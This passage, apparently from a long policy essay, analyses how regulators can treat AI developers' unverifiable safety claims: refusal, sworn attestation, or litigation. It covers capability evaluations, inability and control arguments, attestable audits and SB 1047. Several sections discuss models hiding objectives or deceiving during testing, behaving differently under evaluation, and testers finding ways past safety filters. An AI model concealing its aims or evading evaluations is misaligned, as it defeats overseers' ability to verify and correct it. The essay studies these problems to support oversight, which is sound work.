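# Accepting AI Safety Claims That Regulators Cannot Verify: Refusal, Sworn Attestation with a Public Annotation, or Later Litigation

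## The regulator's three choices and the terms used

Companies that build the most capable AI models now make formal statements to governments about how dangerous those models are, and governments often cannot verify these statements. Suppose a developer tells a regulator, a few weeks before a release, that its new model cannot give meaningful help with a biological weapon. The regulator employs nobody who could design an experiment to test this claim, and it can use the model only as a customer would, with the safeguards on. Biologists and AI researchers also haven't agreed on a test that would settle the question. Where no law requires a permit, the developer can release the model as planned if the regulator doesn't respond.

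Published claims resemble this one but are more hedged. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model under two sets of safeguards, sorts chemical and biological danger into two levels. A model at the lower level, CB-1, can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at the higher level, CB-2, can substitute for the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of new kinds of weapon. Anthropic treats the model as having reached CB-1 and has determined, "with some uncertainty", that it falls short of CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 took the same position. For these models, then, Anthropic no longer makes the flat denial in the example. It denies only that they have reached the higher level, which concerns novel weapons, and it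 calls its automated tests for that level necessary but not sufficient.

The regulator's weak position is also realistic. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the research institute GovAI, found that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so an overseer can hardly compare one biological evaluation with another. The European AI Office, which supervises such models for the EU, is still acquiring its own tests. In February, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio (2026) announced that the Office had chosen it to develop some of them.

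### Refusal, attestation and deferral

The developer's statement in the example is a safety claim, meaning a statement to a regulator or the public about a model's risks or how the developer manages them. More specifically, it is an absence claim, because it denies that the model has some capability. The regulator can respond in three ways.

The regulator can refuse, which means withholding permission, or some legal benefit, until the developer proves the claim. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the regulator decides before release. If the claim is false, the loss falls mostly on the company, which has paid for a model it cannot sell, though theft of the model or misuse by staff could still hurt outsiders. Refusal works badly when a claim is true but nobody can prove it, because the developer loses its sales and the public loses whatever good the model would have done. A regulator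 that refuses also has to say what would count as proof. One candidate is a safety case, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes as a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer writes a separate safety case for each use, such as selling the model to the public or using it in the company's own research.

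The regulator can instead accept the claim on a sworn attestation and add a public annotation. An attestation is a formal statement by a named person or company that a claim is true, with legal consequences if it is false. A sworn attestation is made under oath or under penalty of perjury. The public annotation is an entry in a public record stating that the regulator accepted the claim without verification, and why. The developer must attest to the claim before release but need not prove it, and anyone who later accuses the signer bears the burden of proof. If the claim is false, the people whom the model helps to injure still bear the first loss, as they would if nobody had signed. But the signature identifies a person who may be punished, and the annotation gives customers, insurers and other agencies a warning while there is still time to act.

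Under deferral to litigation, the regulator takes no position on the claim. The model goes on sale, and if the claim proves false, injured people sue or a public authority seeks penalties. Whoever brings the case carries the burden of proof, and in a damages suit must normally show both that the developer was at fault and that the model caused the injury. The court decides after the harm, possibly years later. Until then the injured bear the loss, and the court can shift only as much of it to the developer as the law allows, which may be far less than the whole. Under the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a catastrophic risk is one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage, but a fine under the act cannot exceed $1 million per violation, as Kodama and Chen note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*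 (2026). A private suit can seek more, but the company's assets limit what it can pay.

A regulator can combine these responses. It might refuse general release but accept a sworn statement for release to vetted laboratories. It might accept an attestation for six months and refuse to renew it without better evidence. Litigation usually remains available after an attestation unless a legislature bars it, and a signed statement gives a later plaintiff a specific claim to challenge. The regulator cannot both refuse a claim and defer it to litigation for the same release, because deferring means allowing the release.

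### The developer, its tests and its documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and each law sets its own threshold. According to Kodama and Chen, California's act covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it adds stricter duties for those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The EU's safety duties begin at 10^25 operations for models deployed there, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, prefer a definition based on performance, which includes any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best. They argue that capability bears more directly on risk than the amount of computing does. However, a regulator can apply a computing threshold before anyone has tested the model.

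A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Some are automated. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 the company had set as the mark of notable ability. On a virology quiz with images, it scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.221. Other evaluations rely on people. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate the results. In uplift trials, researchers measure how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Experts' ratings can differ widely. Two of the chemistry experts who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 found its help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, and a third gave it zero on a scale of four. For many of these tests, Anthropic used a version of the model without its trained-in safeguards, because refusals reveal little about its abilities. Anthropic itself ran most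 of the evaluations reported in the card.

Anthropic based its finding that the model falls short of CB-2 on weaknesses that reviewers saw, including few original ideas, poor strategic judgment and plans that ignored practical limits, rather than on any single score. That may well be the right way to judge, but it gives a regulator no calculation to repeat. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the next model's card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the newer model had not crossed the threshold either, and asked what higher number would have crossed it.

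A developer reports all this in a system card. Anthropic publishes one with each release, covering the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decision to deploy it. Less often, it also publishes a risk report on all its models together. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is a similar document under another name. System cards began as voluntary publications, but they now have legal effect. According to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, developers that already disclose the required information in their system cards satisfy the state's reporting duty, and the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

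A safety framework comes earlier and outlasts any one model. It sets out which capabilities the developer would regard as dangerous, how the developer will test for them and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's main framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is the source of the CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and, as Kodama and Chen stress, makes the commitments in it binding. But the company writes its own thresholds, and its framework may include no outside check on whether it has met them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these frameworks and gave one of them 0% on that point because it found no process for a third party to confirm that the safeguards were good enough.

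### Verified, unverified and unverifiable claims

Brundage and colleagues use "verify" to mean confirming whether a claim is true. They think outsiders are right to distrust companies that are "checking their own homework", so for a regulator, a claim is verified once someone independent of the developer has confirmed it, and unverified until then. If the developer in the example reports its model's score on a virology quiz, that claim is unverified, but an outsider with the model and the questions could quickly rerun the quiz.

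The claim that the model cannot help with a weapon is harder to verify, because a model that does poorly on a test may still have the ability. The claim is unverifiable if the regulator cannot confirm or refute it with the methods, access and time it has when it must decide. Whether a claim is unverifiable therefore depends on the regulator's situation as much as on the claim. A better-equipped agency might be able to check the same claim, as might the same agency a year later.

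An unverifiable claim can still be true. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) make this point in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* about what they call fragile claims, those that an independent party cannot reproducibly check or whose evidence does not support the conclusion drawn from it. They also distinguish legal compliance from outside verification. A developer may satisfy a statute with its own signed statement even if no outsider can confirm that the statement is true.

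The three responses are useful when a regulator cannot check a claim in time. When a claim is merely unverified, the obvious course is to verify it. Accepting an oath on something the regulator could have tested in a week saves some work but achieves little else.

### Checking before release and enforcing afterwards

A check before release can change the product before the public has it. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one such case. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October 2026. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of requests for help in evading the screening that DNA suppliers carry out, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused every one. The versions with full safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI sent a variant that again refused every request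 before releasing the model publicly on 17 November. SecureBio had fifteen working days between first access and final report. According to Kodama and Chen's summary, the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, recommends giving evaluators at least twenty. SecureBio's testing found a fault that could be observed, but it would not have proved that there were no others.

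Later enforcement draws on evidence from real users, which no laboratory has. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. A regulator could not have learned about those people from a test in August. However, this evidence becomes available only after someone has tried to misuse a model.

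Models also change after release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company had cut that model's biology blocks by about 85% to stop it turning away legitimate users, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models answer a fixed set of biology prompts, and it shows one Anthropic model going from answering about 37% of the harmless ones to 57% in early November. These changes may be improvements, but they mean that a statement about safeguards describes the model on a particular date. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound audit can mislead within days or weeks. Any of the three responses has to allow for that, whether through an expiry date, a duty to update the sworn statement or a rule about which version of the model a court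 should examine.

### Another meaning of "attestation", and three older regimes

The attestation in the second response is the legal kind, in which a person takes legal responsibility for a statement. Computer engineers use the same word for a technical process. A chip with a built-in secret key signs a digital fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and a remote party checks the signature to learn which code the machine is running. No person vouches for the result or commits perjury if it is wrong. This technique could help a regulator confirm that the model on sale is the one the evaluators tested, but it cannot show that the model is harmless.

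Regulators faced this problem long before AI. Under EU product law, makers of many goods declare for themselves that their products meet the rules. US securities law requires company officers to certify financial reports that the regulator has not audited. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires proof before a new drug is sold, but it lets dietary supplements carry certain claims it has not evaluated, as long as the label states that the agency has not evaluated them. All three practices have lasted long enough to leave a record of what went wrong.

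## When a safety claim cannot be verified

A regulator may be unable to check a safety claim because the claim is that something is absent, the regulator lacks access to the model, experts have not agreed on a test, or the answer can change after release. One claim can face all four obstacles. Separating them is useful because money, access and research each help with some of them but do little about the others.

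### Four obstacles, and what would remove them

One good demonstration would disprove the claim that a model cannot help an amateur make a biological weapon, but no number of failed attempts can prove it, because the next prompt might succeed. More money can pay for more prompts and better testers, and each round of failed attempts makes a hidden ability less likely without ruling it out. If a proof ever becomes possible, it will probably come from research into how models work internally.

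Suppose the developer adds that the model failed the same tests with its safety training removed. A regulator with an ordinary customer account sees only refusals, so it cannot check the statement. In principle, this is the easiest obstacle to remove, since the developer already has that version and could let the regulator test it. Developers are reluctant because of trade secrets and the risk of theft. Seth and Sankarapu compared the access needed to check the evidence in 21 laws and policy documents with the access that independent testers routinely get. They gave California's act their worst rating because checking a claim about catastrophic capability would require access to the model's internals that outside testers do not normally have. They read that act itself but relied on secondary sources for 17 of the 21 documents.

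Sometimes full access would not help, because nobody knows what to measure. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could automate AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A regulator with the same model and tests would face the same difficulty. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for both AI research and novel weapons, so "does not cross the threshold" may not mean the same thing in two successive documents. Research could establish which test scores correspond to real ability, but how much ability is too much is a political decision.

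Finally, a claim can be true on the day of release and false a month later, even if nobody lied. A developer might publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and correctly state that the model cannot break into a company network. Users can then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of successful attacks. They can also add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it learn from its failed attempts. The developer can pay for repeated testing, but it cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A developer who keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw the model if a later test goes badly, though *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) points out that this works only while the weights are secure.

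### What a run of failures proves

Simple statistics show how much testers learn when a model keeps failing. Suppose they ask it to complete a dangerous task *n* times and it fails every time. Let *p* be its true chance of success on each try. If the tries are independent, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When *p* is large, such a run is very unlikely, so the testers can reject every value of *p* that would make it less than 5% likely. The borderline value satisfies

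(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the borderline value of *p*, which is the 95% upper bound on the success rate, is about 3/*n*.

After 300 failures, the bound is 3/300, or 1%. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would still fail all 300 tries about 5% of the time. Whether 1% is reassuring depends on how often people will try. At that rate, a user who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, though they may not recognise a good answer among the bad ones. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require three million tries without a success, which is feasible with an automated quiz but not with a panel of weapons experts.

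The formula also assumes that the tries are independent. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to a single try than to 300, so the real bound may be much weaker than the one the formula gives.

Even a large and varied set of tests bounds the success rate only for the kinds of attempts the testers made. Suppose 2% of later attempts use a method the testers did not have, and this method works half the time. The overall success rate is then 1%, even if every other attempt fails. If the testers had recorded 30,000 failures with the methods they had, their bound would be 0.01%, a hundredth of the actual rate.

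*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes such a case with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. On a cybersecurity benchmark, the model exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. A later project called Naptime gave the same model better scaffolding, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. If the first test had consisted of 300 tasks, its 95% confidence interval would have run from about 3% to 8%. That interval would have been correct for the original set-up but useless for predicting the results with the new one. A model may also behave differently under test than in use.

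Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. This is somewhat too pessimistic for a regulator worried about human misuse, as they partly concede. Testers need to get more out of the model than an attacker would, not find everything it could ever do. They can also have advantages an attacker lacks, such as a version without safety training and permission to fine-tune it. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could probably outdo amateurs this way, but perhaps not a state. Testers lose these advantages if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them.

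### Arguments that a model is too weak to be dangerous

A developer who concludes that a model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous capabilities is relying on further premises. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) tried to list these premises in *Declare and Justify*. In the usual procedure, evaluators think of ways a model could cause harm and design proxy tasks, which are harmless substitutes for the dangerous ones. If they cannot get the model to do these tasks, the developer treats it as lacking the dangerous capability.

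That inference depends on the evaluators having thought of every relevant route to harm. It also depends on the proxy being a necessary step, so that a model that fails the proxy must fail the real task too. A quiz on laboratory methods does not meet this condition if a model that fails it from memory could still help a user by searching the literature. The evaluators must also have elicited the model's best performance, and the GPT-4 Turbo case shows they may not have. Barnett and Thiergart thought experts could perhaps justify all this for human misuse, with a great deal of work. They saw no way to justify it for harm by AI systems acting on their own, because such a system might find routes that no human had considered.

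Claims about future models need even more premises. Developers often look for precursor abilities, simpler skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one. A precursor gives warning only if it does appear first and the gap is long enough for a test to be run in between. Barnett and Thiergart found no method for predicting how long the gap will be, or whether there will be one. A regulator that accepts a claim for the next six months relies on this kind of forecast.

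Barnett and Thiergart proposed that regulators require developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that development stop if the justification is inadequate. Publishing the assumptions is attractive because it breaks one claim that nobody can check into several smaller ones, some of which outsiders can check. The requirement to stop is far more demanding because, by Barnett and Thiergart's own account, nobody could justify the assumptions about autonomous systems. A strict panel would therefore have had to halt development of any model whose safety case relied on those assumptions.

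Clymer and colleagues had already set out how a developer might argue the point in full. They call it an inability argument, and they illustrate it with a robber who will not steal a diamond because he is an infant. The developer would have to defend five subclaims:

1. A red team has designed proxy tasks that the model would have to master before it could carry out the harmful strategies.
2. The model fails these tasks even after fine-tuning on examples of people doing them.
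3. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
4. The model will still fail the tasks throughout the period of use, whatever it learns and however users modify it.
5. The red team is about as good as the people who would misuse the model at finding strategies.

The third subclaim is weaker than it looks because fine-tuning can fail when there are too few examples, when the training process goes wrong, or when the model would have solved the task in a way the examples did not cover. Clymer and colleagues wrote that researchers did not understand these conditions well. The fifth subclaim is also hard to establish, since no red team will find the best possible scaffolding.

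A margin of safety is meant to address both problems. The developer also tests the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and on its component steps. A model that fails even the easy versions would need a very large improvement to become dangerous, so moderate errors in the testing do not matter. Clymer and colleagues rated the argument as strong when the margin is wide enough, and they gave GPT-2, a small early language model, as a case where it plainly works. It is less clear how wide the margin must be, given that scaffolding alone raised the success rate fourteenfold in the Naptime case.

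They also predicted that the inability argument would stop working as AI systems became more capable. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities, so its developer could no longer argue that it was unable to cause harm. Developers would then turn to control arguments, conceding that the model could do harm but claiming that their safeguards prevent it.

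### How Anthropic words the limit

This change came quickly for biological weapons. Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 far enough below its threshold, which closely resembled today's CB-1, to release it with ordinary protections. It could not say the same of its next flagship, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the new model did clearly better on some proxy tasks and that some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from anything they had tested. The company had not determined that the model needed stronger protections, but because it "could not rule out the need" for them, it added filters that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers and tightened security for the weights.

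This followed from a rule in Anthropic's own policy, which required the higher standard if a model reached a threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was far enough below the threshold, as a company must when a regulator refuses unverified claims, but failure to show this led to extra safeguards instead of a blocked release. The 2025 report adds that determining a model's status takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold. This is awkward for a regulator with a fixed deadline, because the most important claims will take the longest to check.

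Unlike "the model cannot do it", "we cannot rule it out" describes the developer's evidence. An outsider who reads the test reports can judge whether it is fair, and an officer could honestly swear to it. But the regulator learns little from it about how likely the danger is, and would learn almost nothing if the developer said it about every model.

Since then the wording has varied with the capability. In February 2026 Anthropic adopted a new version of its policy that relies less on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic is candid here about what tests can settle, but the change probably makes an outsider's job harder, since an overall judgment has more parts to dispute than a threshold does. In July, Anthropic still stated flatly that Claude Opus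 5 "does not cross" the threshold for automating AI research, and added that the model was not close to substituting for Anthropic's own research staff. This is a margin-of-safety argument based on the company's experience of its own staff.

The September cards are more guarded. In addition to hedging about novel weapons, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour in Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The August risk report comes closer to the published list of assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart wanted. It breaks the case about misaligned behaviour into numbered claims, one of which is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. It also lists limitations, including that models might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic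 believes and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

By November the case for general release had shifted to the control argument. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic explains that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow it to offer Fable to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos, the same model with lighter safeguards. Clymer and colleagues expected this progression. For a regulator, though, it replaces one absence claim with another, that no user can get round the safeguards. The new claim is at least easier to refute, because outsiders can attack the product on sale. Anthropic's testers had already found a few potentially effective ways past the 2025 filters, and the company says it then blocked them.

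### Evidence from inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu argue that examining a model's internal workings might establish an absence that watching its behaviour cannot. In their sense, a claim can be fragile even when outsiders can reproduce the evidence, because the evidence may not support the conclusion. An outsider could repeat the 300 failed trials exactly and get the same result, but the conclusion that the model is harmless would be just as fragile.

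They then sort claims by the evidence each one needs:

| Type of claim | Tests of behaviour | Evidence from inside the model |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on bias, or robustness to specified changes | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has a capability | Sufficient | Not needed |
| The model has no hidden objective | Insufficient | Needed |
| The model does not deceive | Insufficient | Needed |

The top half of the table is sound, because a successful demonstration proves that a model has a capability, and a bound on error rates holds for cases drawn from the same population as the test. Seth and Sankarapu reason that a model that conceals an aim during testing leaves the same record as one that never had it, so more testing of the same kind cannot tell them apart.

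The table has no row, however, for the claim that regulators hear most often, "This model cannot help with a weapon", which asserts the absence of a capability. Seth and Sankarapu say in their abstract that behavioural tests cannot verify limits on catastrophic capability, but in their recommendations they praise behavioural evaluation for "bounded capabilities". Both can be right, depending on the case. Behavioural tests may well be enough for a decision about misuse if the model fails easy versions of the task, the testers have better tools than any likely attacker, and the weights are secure. They are not enough if the model is close to the threshold or anyone can download it.

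As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary pilot with three kinds of internal evidence. The first is a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether the model should refuse a prompt. The second is activation patching, in which researchers alter parts of that activity to find which components cause the refusal. The third is a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the mechanism arose during that training. An independent verifier would reproduce all three in a sealed computing environment, check the results against minimum scores fixed in advance, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

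Some evidence suggests that such methods work. In one cited experiment, probes separated honest from strategically deceptive answers with scores between 0.96 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. In a blind contest, teams with interpretability tools did better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data, but that difference in access makes it hard to tell how much the tools contributed.

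Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that this does not yet close the gap. They consider the simpler methods feasible on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (weights), but describe full activation patching on the largest models in a sealed environment as aspirational. A probe can give reproducible results without finding the mechanism that matters, and a developer could train a model to score well on the probe. Seth and Sankarapu hope that agreement between three different methods will make both problems less likely. If the pilot fails, they want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to prove.

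Two further problems would remain even if the pilot went well. First, researchers measure a probe's accuracy on examples of deception they have collected, so the score has the same weakness as the 3/*n* bound and may not hold for a kind of deception missing from the collection. Second, Seth and Sankarapu's example claim, that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons, is about a safeguard. To show that the model lacks the knowledge altogether, a verifier would need to establish that the knowledge is absent from the network, and the three methods do not obviously do that.

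### Proving which test someone ran

A more modest question is whether the developer ran the test it reports, on the model it sells. Cryptography can largely answer this. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure in which developer and auditor need not trust each other. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed and encrypted area inside a processor that even the computer's owner cannot look into, and on the signing chip introduced earlier. It proceeds as follows:

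1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the code that will run them.
2. The sealed environment starts from publicly known software and creates a fresh encryption key. The chip signs a statement of which software is running and which key belongs to it, and both parties check the signature.
3. The developer encrypts the model's weights with that key and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the questions and code. Neither sees the other's material.
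4. Inside the environment, the software computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one number in the file. It then runs the test and produces a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement that ties together the fingerprints of the model and the test and the result. The statement goes into a public log.
6. When a customer later uses the model in such an environment, the software compares its fingerprint with the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed record linking it to the audited model.

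An outsider who checks the signatures can therefore confirm that this test, run on these weights, gave this score, without seeing the weights or the questions. That removes much of the access obstacle and rules out some simple frauds, such as testing one model and selling another. The outsider must still trust the maker of the hardware, and researchers have found attacks on several such systems. Running the audit on hardware from several makers gives stronger assurance about the result, but a single broken system could then leak the weights or the questions.

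Schnabl and colleagues tested a small prototype, running a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on three standard benchmarks with 500 prompts each. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $5.80 in the sealed environment and $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. The researchers expected newer hardware to cut the extra cost to perhaps five times the normal price. Memory limits also forced them to compress the model, and the compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one. A developer claiming that a model lacks a dangerous capability could therefore obtain a valid signature on a weakened copy's failed test and present it as evidence about the full model.

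A signed result does not show whether the test was any good. The chip signs the result of ten easy questions in the same way as that of a year's expert work, and a member of the public who sees only the fingerprint of a secret test cannot tell which it was. The regulator who approved the questions can, but only as well as current science allows. The fingerprint of a model's weights also does not cover everything that determines what the model can do. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the fingerprint, which shows that the old result no longer applies, but scaffolding can change what a model can do without changing its weights. If someone had attested GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score in this way, the signature would have remained valid and the fingerprint would still have matched when the same model reached 100% with scaffolding.

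## What a sworn attestation commits the signer to

A chip's signature can show which test a developer ran, but it doesn't make anyone liable for the conclusion drawn from that test. A regulator that accepts a claim on someone's word is relying on that person's liability if the claim is false. That liability depends on who signs, what the statement asserts, what state of mind makes a false statement punishable, and what the penalty is.

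The signer should know the facts and have the power to act on them, but in a large company one person often doesn't have both. The head of the testing team knows which tests went badly but can't stop the release, and the chief executive, who can, may have read only a summary. Legislators usually pick someone senior, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does for financial reports, because a senior officer can demand answers from the testing team. A company can also sign in its own name, but it can't be imprisoned if the attestation is false.

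The law could punish only signers who knew their statement was false, as it does for perjury. It could instead punish careless signers too, excusing a mistake only if it was honest and reasonable. Or it could punish every false statement, whatever the signer believed, though few sensible officers would then sign anything about an AI model.

The penalty for a false statement may be prison for the signer, a fine for the company, or the loss of whatever the statement obtained. If a regulator allowed a release because of a statement that proves false, the law could let the regulator withdraw permission without showing that anyone lied.

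### Three ways to word one claim

Suppose the developer in the opening example wants to reassure the regulator about capability X, which is the ability to give meaningful help with a biological weapon. An officer could swear to any of these sentences:

1. "The model lacks capability X."
2. "We ran tests T and found no X."
3. "After reasonable inquiry, I believe the model lacks X."

The first statement is about the model, the second is about what the company did, and the third is mostly about the officer, although the three sound like stronger and weaker versions of one statement.

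| Wording | What makes it false | What a perjury case must prove | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks X | The model has X | The model has X and the officer knew it | The conclusion, without the evidence |
| We ran T and found no X | The company did not run T, or T did reveal X | The records contradict the statement and the officer knew it | The evidence, which experts can judge |
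| After reasonable inquiry, I believe it lacks X | The officer did not believe it, or made no reasonable inquiry | What the officer really thought, or that the officer knew the inquiry was inadequate | An insider's overall judgment |

Suppose all 300 attempts in the company's official tests failed, but one of its engineers made 20 more with better scaffolding and two succeeded. An officer who knows about and understands the engineer's results cannot honestly sign the first or third sentence. The same officer could sign the second without committing perjury if T refers only to the official tests, because perjury requires a false statement and the sentence would be misleading but true. An officer who had not been told about the 20 attempts could sign all three sentences without committing perjury, though the inquiry behind the third might not have been reasonable.

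A small addition to the second sentence would close most of this gap: "T is a complete list of the tests for X that anyone at the company ran, with all the results." Leaving out the 20 attempts would then make the statement false, and an officer who had not heard of any attempts like these would have a strong reason to ask whether there were any.

With that addition, the regulator learns most from the second wording. The first adds only the signer's confidence to evidence the regulator has not seen, although it appears to promise more. The third is still worth having because an officer may know of doubts among the staff that don't appear in any test result. A regulator would do best to ask for the second and third and omit the first.

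### Why an honest mistake is not perjury

Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that perjury in California requires a defendant to have wilfully stated that something was true while knowing that it was false. An officer who reads the test reports, believes them and signs has not committed perjury, even if the model later helps someone to kill people. Requiring an oath can therefore press officers to say what they believe, but it can't ensure that their beliefs are correct. If mistakes were also crimes, only careless officers would sign.

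Section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement the speaker knows to be false. An officer who swears without qualification that a model lacks X, but doesn't know whether it does, is therefore treated as if they knew the statement was false, even if they meant to be honest. The third wording avoids this problem because the officer swears only to believing that the model lacks X.

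Having to prove knowledge makes convictions hard to obtain, but it helps a regulator facing an unverifiable claim by moving part of the dispute from the model to the company's records. Experts may never agree on what a model could have done on a given date, but emails, test logs and colleagues' testimony can show what an officer had heard by then. But an officer can avoid conviction by not finding out. That is a reason to make the signer swear to the inquiry as well as the belief, and to describe the inquiry in enough detail for someone to check.

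### Senate Bill 1047

California came close to requiring sworn safety claims about AI models. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to others of similar ability. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March version, explains the bill's central idea, the "positive safety determination". A developer could make one only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one.

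Hazardous capabilities included enabling a weapon that causes mass casualties and enabling cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A capability counted even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. The developer also had to allow a reasonable margin for safety, similar to the one Clymer and colleagues wanted in an inability argument. In the first wording, this was a demanding absence claim.

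The April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) sets out the procedure:

1. Before training a model, the developer decides whether it can make the determination. One permitted ground is that the model will score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that plainly lacks hazardous capabilities, or than one that already has a determination, and will be no more capable in general.
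2. If the developer makes the determination, it sends a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, a certification under penalty of perjury that gives the basis for its conclusion.
3. If it cannot make the determination, it may still train the model, but it must secure the weights, be able to shut the model down and follow a written safety protocol. It must not start if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains.
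4. After training, a developer without a determination tests the model. If the results justify a determination, it can make one then and must submit its methods and results.
5. A developer that made an early determination in good faith and got it wrong remains in compliance if it reports the error within 30 days of finishing training and stops operating the model until it has met the duties in step 3.

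The developer thus made the determination itself. The bill did not require the Division's approval, though some later papers describe the determination as a finding by the state. A developer that made a sworn statement was exempt from a set of duties. The Division was also to publish summaries of its findings from developers' annual reports, which is fairly close to a public annotation.

The scheme's first step had a weakness. A model that already had a determination could serve as the benchmark for the next one, so a single mistaken determination could have excused a series of later models, even though each had a truthful certificate.

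By 5 June, the California Legislature had renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption". The new name was more accurate because it described what the developer received and no longer suggested that anyone had established the model's safety. The bill now allowed developers to decide whether a model qualified ("may"), instead of requiring them to, as the April text had ("shall"). They had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model lacked hazardous capabilities and would not come close to them, rather than exclude the possibility. The bill specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty. The bill also now covered only models whose training compute had cost more than $100 million.

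The June text of the bill required developers without an exemption to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with it. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign. Every developer of a covered model would therefore have made a sworn statement, but those with the most dangerous models would have sworn to their own conduct, which they were in a position to know.

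The final amendments dropped the oath and, according to Brookings, replaced the penalty of perjury with California's ordinary civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. They also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard developed through hundreds of years of court decisions. At Anthropic's request, they allowed the attorney general to sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. The legislature passed this version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

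### The fear of prison

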